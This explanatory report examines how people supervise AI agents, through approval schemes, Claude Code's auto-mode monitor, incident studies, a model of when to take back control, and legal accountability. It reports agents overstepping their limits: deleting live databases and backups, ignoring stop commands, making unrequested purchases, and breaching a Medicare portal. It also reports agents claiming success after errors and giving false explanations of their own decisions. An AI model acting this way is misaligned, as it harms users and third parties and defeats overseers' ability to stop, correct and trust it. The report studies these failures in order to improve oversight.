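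As in medicine, it helps if the reviewer records her own judgment before she sees the computer's. Comparing these first judgments with her final decisions shows how often the computer changed her mind.

Outsiders need access to this evidence because the organisation has an interest in a favourable result. The Royal Commission recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and consider creating a body to audit them. The New Daily complained in April 2026 that neither the legal framework the inquiry called for nor the auditing body existed yet.

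Finally, reviewers' corrections should reach whoever maintains the system. If a tribunal keeps cancelling debts for the same reason, the agency should either appeal or change the calculation for everyone. The inquiry recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions and report them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions.

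## AI agents that act without step-by-step approval

A welfare official who reviews a computer's decision usually has one result to check. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions before it produces a result, and some of them immediately change files, accounts or databases. People who use agents have to choose which actions to review.

An agent is built around a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The user gives the model a goal, and the model chooses a first action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *goal autonomy*, which only the user has, from *solution autonomy*, which the user hands to the agent. Companies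 define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI emphasises completing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises the model's control over its own process and tools.

### Where to put the person

A user can approve every action beforehand, approve only the risky ones, watch the agent work and stop it if necessary, or review the result afterwards. If she approves only the risky actions, the designer can identify them with fixed rules or a second AI model, or rely on the agent to pause and ask. An agent that has misunderstood its task may not ask, much as a Waymo car that fails to detect a closed lane doesn't request help with it.

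Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode that combines rules with a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder without approval, because the user can restore earlier versions. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, go to the second model, which allows or blocks them. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

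Researchers have also tried to rate agents by autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that some scales describe the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead scores individual actions from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. Routine checks that a system is still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. The scores are Claude's own estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Scoring autonomy and risk separately is still useful, because a very autonomous agent needs little supervision if it can't do much harm.

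### One coding task, from reading files to a live database

Suppose the owner of an online shop notices that some customers have two accounts and asks an agent to merge them. The agent writes a script that treats two accounts with the same surname and postcode as one person. This rule would also merge a father's account with his daughter's.

| Step | What changes | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
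| Read the shop's code and the layout of its database | Nothing | Nothing to undo, unless the agent sends private data elsewhere |
| Write the script | Files in the project folder | Yes, by restoring the earlier version |
| Test the script on a copy of the database | The copy | Yes, by making a new copy |
| Add the script to the code that other programmers use | Shared code | Mostly, though colleagues may have built on it |
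| Run the script on the live database | Real accounts and orders | Only from a backup, which lacks the latest orders |
| Email the affected customers | Their inboxes | No |

The agent makes its mistake in the second step, when it is easy to fix, but the harm comes in the fifth. If the owner approves only the command for the live database, she may see a single line with the script's name and nothing about surnames. She would do better to check the matching rule before the test and, afterwards, the list of merged accounts, which would show the father and daughter with different first names.

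A backup gives no protection against an agent that can delete it too. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, a coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. Another coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues argue that a typed instruction is only a request, which the model might not follow. A dependable limit has to be built into the agent's access. The shop's owner could let the agent read the live database but not change it, keep the backup in a separate account, and have the script hide duplicate accounts for a month before anyone deletes them.

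### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's study of autonomy covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the moment the agent stops.)

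Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from prior approval to live supervision.

That is plausible, but the figures are also compatible with weaker supervision. An agent that runs without asking for approval gives its user more occasions to interrupt. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who distrusted the tool may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Most importantly, nobody counted the errors that users missed, so the 9% interruption rate doesn't measure how good the supervision was.

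The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Few people will watch a screen attentively for that long.

People also supervised harder tasks less. In traffic from Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to see. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, but if those were evenly spread, an agent that takes 200 actions would take 1.6 irreversible ones on average.

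Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are useful, though Anthropic acknowledges they may not come at the right moments. All these figures come from one company's products, and Claude did much of the classifying.

### Why frequent requests weaken review

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all the commands may have been harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Plans are easier to judge than lines of code, and users are asked to approve them less often. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

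Anthropic tested attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Each session included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Auto mode judged the same commands. The company's figures imply the following split.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
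| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the earlier evidence on rare targets, because a run of harmless requests makes the next one look harmless too.

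The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. Anthropic also ran the study, and it benefits when customers let its agent run longer. Still, a careful programmer would have to be several times better than these testers to match auto mode.

Users can also respond to too many approval requests by turning them off, which lets the agent act without asking first. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

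In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. For these users, a second machine now approves or blocks most risky actions before they run, and the person mostly reviews results. In an earlier test, the second machine missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

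Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that need a check, and ten are dangerous. At those rates, auto mode would stop about eight of the ten and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions, and the agent would usually have to try again after each wrongful block. A person who performed like the testers would read all 10,000 requests and stop one or two of the ten dangerous actions.

Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who actually checks each action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. That seems right, because a person who receives three requests a week, one of which would be the shop owner's merge, has time to read them.

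### What 695 incidents have in common

Wang and colleagues studied what happens when supervision fails. They searched 3,754 records from two public collections of reported AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, for cases involving agents, and kept 695 after removing duplicates and cases that didn't fit. A check of 280 records that the search had passed over found 23 more that belonged. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the relevant ones, although all 23 fit the existing categories.

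They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure and two levels of autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each of the system's contributions. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the user only delegates, approves or observes. The percentages below come from their counts. There were 453 incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy, and an incident can involve several failures.

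| Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **During the work** | | |
| Users don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 14% | 10% |
| Users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 41% | 17% |
| Users can't see what the agent is doing | 4% | 8% |
| Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 10% | 15% |
| The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 38% | 38% |
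| **When something goes wrong** | | |
| Nobody notices the error before it has further effects | 25% | 16% |
| Somebody notices, but too late to prevent the effect | 1% | 22% |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 6% | 7% |
| Nobody can undo or repair the harm | 5% | 8% |
| **Over time** | | |
| The agent's behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 9% | 5% |
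| Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 4% | 12% |
| Users become dependent on the agent | 11% | 2% |

As AI systems gain autonomy, the errors that increase most are those people notice too late. A system with low autonomy that misunderstands a request usually gives a bad answer, which the user can ignore, but a highly autonomous one may act before the user sees the mistake. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas an agent that could only search would have given him a list.

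Wang and colleagues conclude from cases like this that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how someone sets up the agent, not only on the model. Stronger models alone may therefore not prevent such failures. The failures can also harm people who never used the agent. For example, one agent removed a gym member from a waiting list and then could not restore the person's place.

They also claim that less autonomy changes how agents fail but not whether they fail. The incidents don't establish this, because the collections don't record how often agents worked without trouble. Asking for approval before a purchase might prevent most unwanted purchases, even if other failures remained. Every category appears at both levels of autonomy, but this is not very surprising, since the categories are broad and nearly two thirds of the incidents had low autonomy.

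The two groups differ in more than autonomy. Many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots or voice assistants, while the high-autonomy cases mostly come from recent years. News coverage also favours dramatic failures. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from the sizes of the differences. The gap in late interventions (1% against 22%) is easier to trust than the others, because it is easy to see why people would intervene late when an agent takes many steps alone.

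### A model of when to take back control

One error by an agent can lead to more. If an agent misreads a failed test, it may edit the wrong file, and the result of that edit can mislead it again. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of how a supervisor should respond.

The model has two states. In one, a person directs the work with AI help and chooses how much effort to spend on checking. In the other, the agent works alone with a small automatic safeguard. The supervisor can move the project between the two. Errors arrive at a rate that rises after each error and then falls again. In a simplified form:

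error rate = baseline + sum over past errors of (boost × e^(−decay × time since that error))

Suppose an agent's baseline rate is 0.1 errors an hour, and each error raises the rate by 0.4, an increase that halves every hour. If the agent made one error an hour ago and another just now, the rate is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 an hour. After three hours without another error, it falls to about 0.18. In the simulations, checking reduces only the part of the rate due to past errors, so checking at half the maximum effort would lower the rate from 0.7 to 0.4.

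The supervisor's score rises with the project's progress and final quality, and falls with the person's time, the checking, each handover and unstable results. Yan and colleagues trained a program by trial and error in simulation to find a good policy. The scores below are useful only for comparison, and higher is better.

| Policy | Agent in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
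|---|---|---|
| Switch, using the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switch, knowing only how many errors there have been | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Never switch | −98.1 | −96.0 |

The best of these policies makes a person more likely to take over after a run of errors and returns control to the agent after a period with few errors. A recent run of errors can justify more checking even if the project looks fine again. Switching control without knowing when errors happened can be worse than leaving a person in control throughout (right-hand column). The best division of control also depends on cost and on how much each error raises the chance of further errors. When the agent started in control, the person had control 0.9% of the time if that increase was half its usual size, 46% at the usual size, and 74% at 1.5 times the usual size.

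The model assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly, that checking makes later errors less likely, and that each error's severity follows the same distribution however closely errors cluster. The first assumption is the most likely to fail, since nobody noticed the error in time in 152 of Wang and colleagues' incidents. Yan and colleagues agree that delayed detection would let errors accumulate and might make continuous supervision more valuable. The model doesn't cover an emergency stop, because the switch takes a random amount of time. It includes a penalty for each handover but assumes that the person taking over needs no time to understand what the agent has been doing, although drivers taking over from an automated car do need such time.

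There is some evidence that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues analysed records of coding agents and of agents doing other multi-step tasks, and predicted later errors better when they used the history of earlier ones. But they call this analysis exploratory, and the coding test contained only 52 errors. Errors might also cluster because part of a task is difficult, in which case a person who takes over will find it difficult too. The model supports a modest rule that two errors close together are a reason to look more closely, even if the agent appears to have fixed both.

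### Permission withdrawn, and a breach to answer for

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had not revealed. It then built new tests from those failures, trained the model further, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately, and let users see and control more of what the model did. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

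OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so testing has to come with monitoring and a way to pause or withdraw access. Permission of this kind depends on the system's record. Utah's pilot plans to remove review in stages as the record improves, while OpenAI paused access when the record got worse. The pause was easy because few people had access. It would be far more expensive for a company whose customers depend on an agent every day.

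In the second case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, while researching the country's public spending on medicines during an internal test in June 2026. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI said that it found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models had taken actions it did not intend.

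OpenAI noticed the activity in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security problems. It said it had needed the time to establish the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay unacceptable, and his government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. He also acknowledged that Australia's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

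In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new safeguards, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI could hardly hold anyone else responsible for the breach, because it had made the model, set up the test and run the agent itself, and there was no customer or junior operator to blame. It had to explain itself in public, but the hearing did not settle whether it was liable. Responsibility is harder to assign for most agents, because one company makes the model, another builds a product with it, and a third uses the product.

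### Who answers for an agent

British financial regulators want a named person to be responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, senior staff are personally accountable for their part of a firm's business, and the firm is accountable too. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had suggested it was unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence. But according to Reed and colleagues, the Mills Review, which the FCA published in 2026, recognised that the regulator may struggle to identify who was really responsible for an agent's decision, and left the question to later reform.

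A named person has a reason to ask awkward questions before the firm starts using an agent. The Dutch tax authority shows what happens without one. Its automated scoring wrongly marked thousands of benefit claimants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation is responsible for the output it uses from such a system.

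US defence software rules hold developers accountable for the code that AI writes for them. This is reasonable as long as developers can read and test what they submit. If an agent produces more code than developers have time to read, the rules make them responsible for work they have barely seen, and they could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over.

Reed and colleagues would keep the bank as the main responsible party but give more duties to the companies that make and adapt the AI, according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. They argue that a person can fairly be held responsible for a risk only if she knows about it and can control it. A bank may not know how the maker trained the model or where it tends to fail, and the maker doesn't know how the bank will use it. Neither can rely on the agent's own account of its decisions,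 since a language model can give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the real cause.

They also point out that firms have a perverse incentive to monitor their agents less, because close monitoring produces evidence against the firm, and a firm that hardly looks can claim it did not know. A regulator could counter this by treating a lack of records as a breach in itself.

The best objection to moving responsibility away from the user is that people can predict the limits of an agent's actions even when they can't predict the actions themselves. If the shop's owner lets an agent delete accounts, she can foresee that it might delete the wrong ones, even though she can't foresee that it will confuse a father with his daughter. It is therefore fair to hold a firm, or a named manager within it, responsible for what the agent had access to, whether the backups worked, and who was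 supposed to check.

The maker should answer for faults that users can't see or fix. An agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones, and the error went into more than 170 applications. It makes little sense to leave each customer to discover the same fault separately. The maker should also answer for a stop control that fails, because a user supervising an agent live can't be expected to do more than watch it and notice problems. A research director at Meta who was supervising an agent noticed it deleting her email and repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going until she reached her computer and shut it down. By then it had deleted more than 200 messages.

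### How far an agent resembles an autopilot

A coding agent with broad access lacks most of the features that make it reasonable to supervise an autopilot lightly, though its owner can add some of them.

The agent can take many kinds of action, and the shop's owner can't use any single number to check whether it merged the right accounts. She can limit what it does by restricting its access. An agent that may only read the database and propose changes has far fewer ways to cause harm, even if its reasoning is just as hard to check.

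The supervisor may have no relevant training. The shop's owner, for example, may be using an agent because she can't write the script herself. She can still judge a list of merged customers, so the agent should show its work in a form she understands. An experienced programmer, like the pilot, has the training but may lose practice as the agent does more of the work.

An agent can act much faster than a person can respond, as the nine-second deletion showed. But an agent's actions can usually wait, unlike decisions aboard an aircraft in flight. An owner can delay a deletion for a day with almost no harm, so requiring approval before irreversible actions is practical for agents in a way that it isn't for missile defence or collision warnings.

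Agents often fail without warning, and one that has made a mistake may report that the task is complete. A blocked action or a request for clarification alerts people somewhat as an autopilot's alarm does, but only to problems that the software detects.

Independent investigation is the weakest point. Wang and colleagues found that the two public collections of incidents don't record details investigators would want: how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to ask for approval, and whether anyone could undo the result. In the Medicare case, OpenAI examined its own agent's activity for weeks before the Australian government knew there was anything to investigate.
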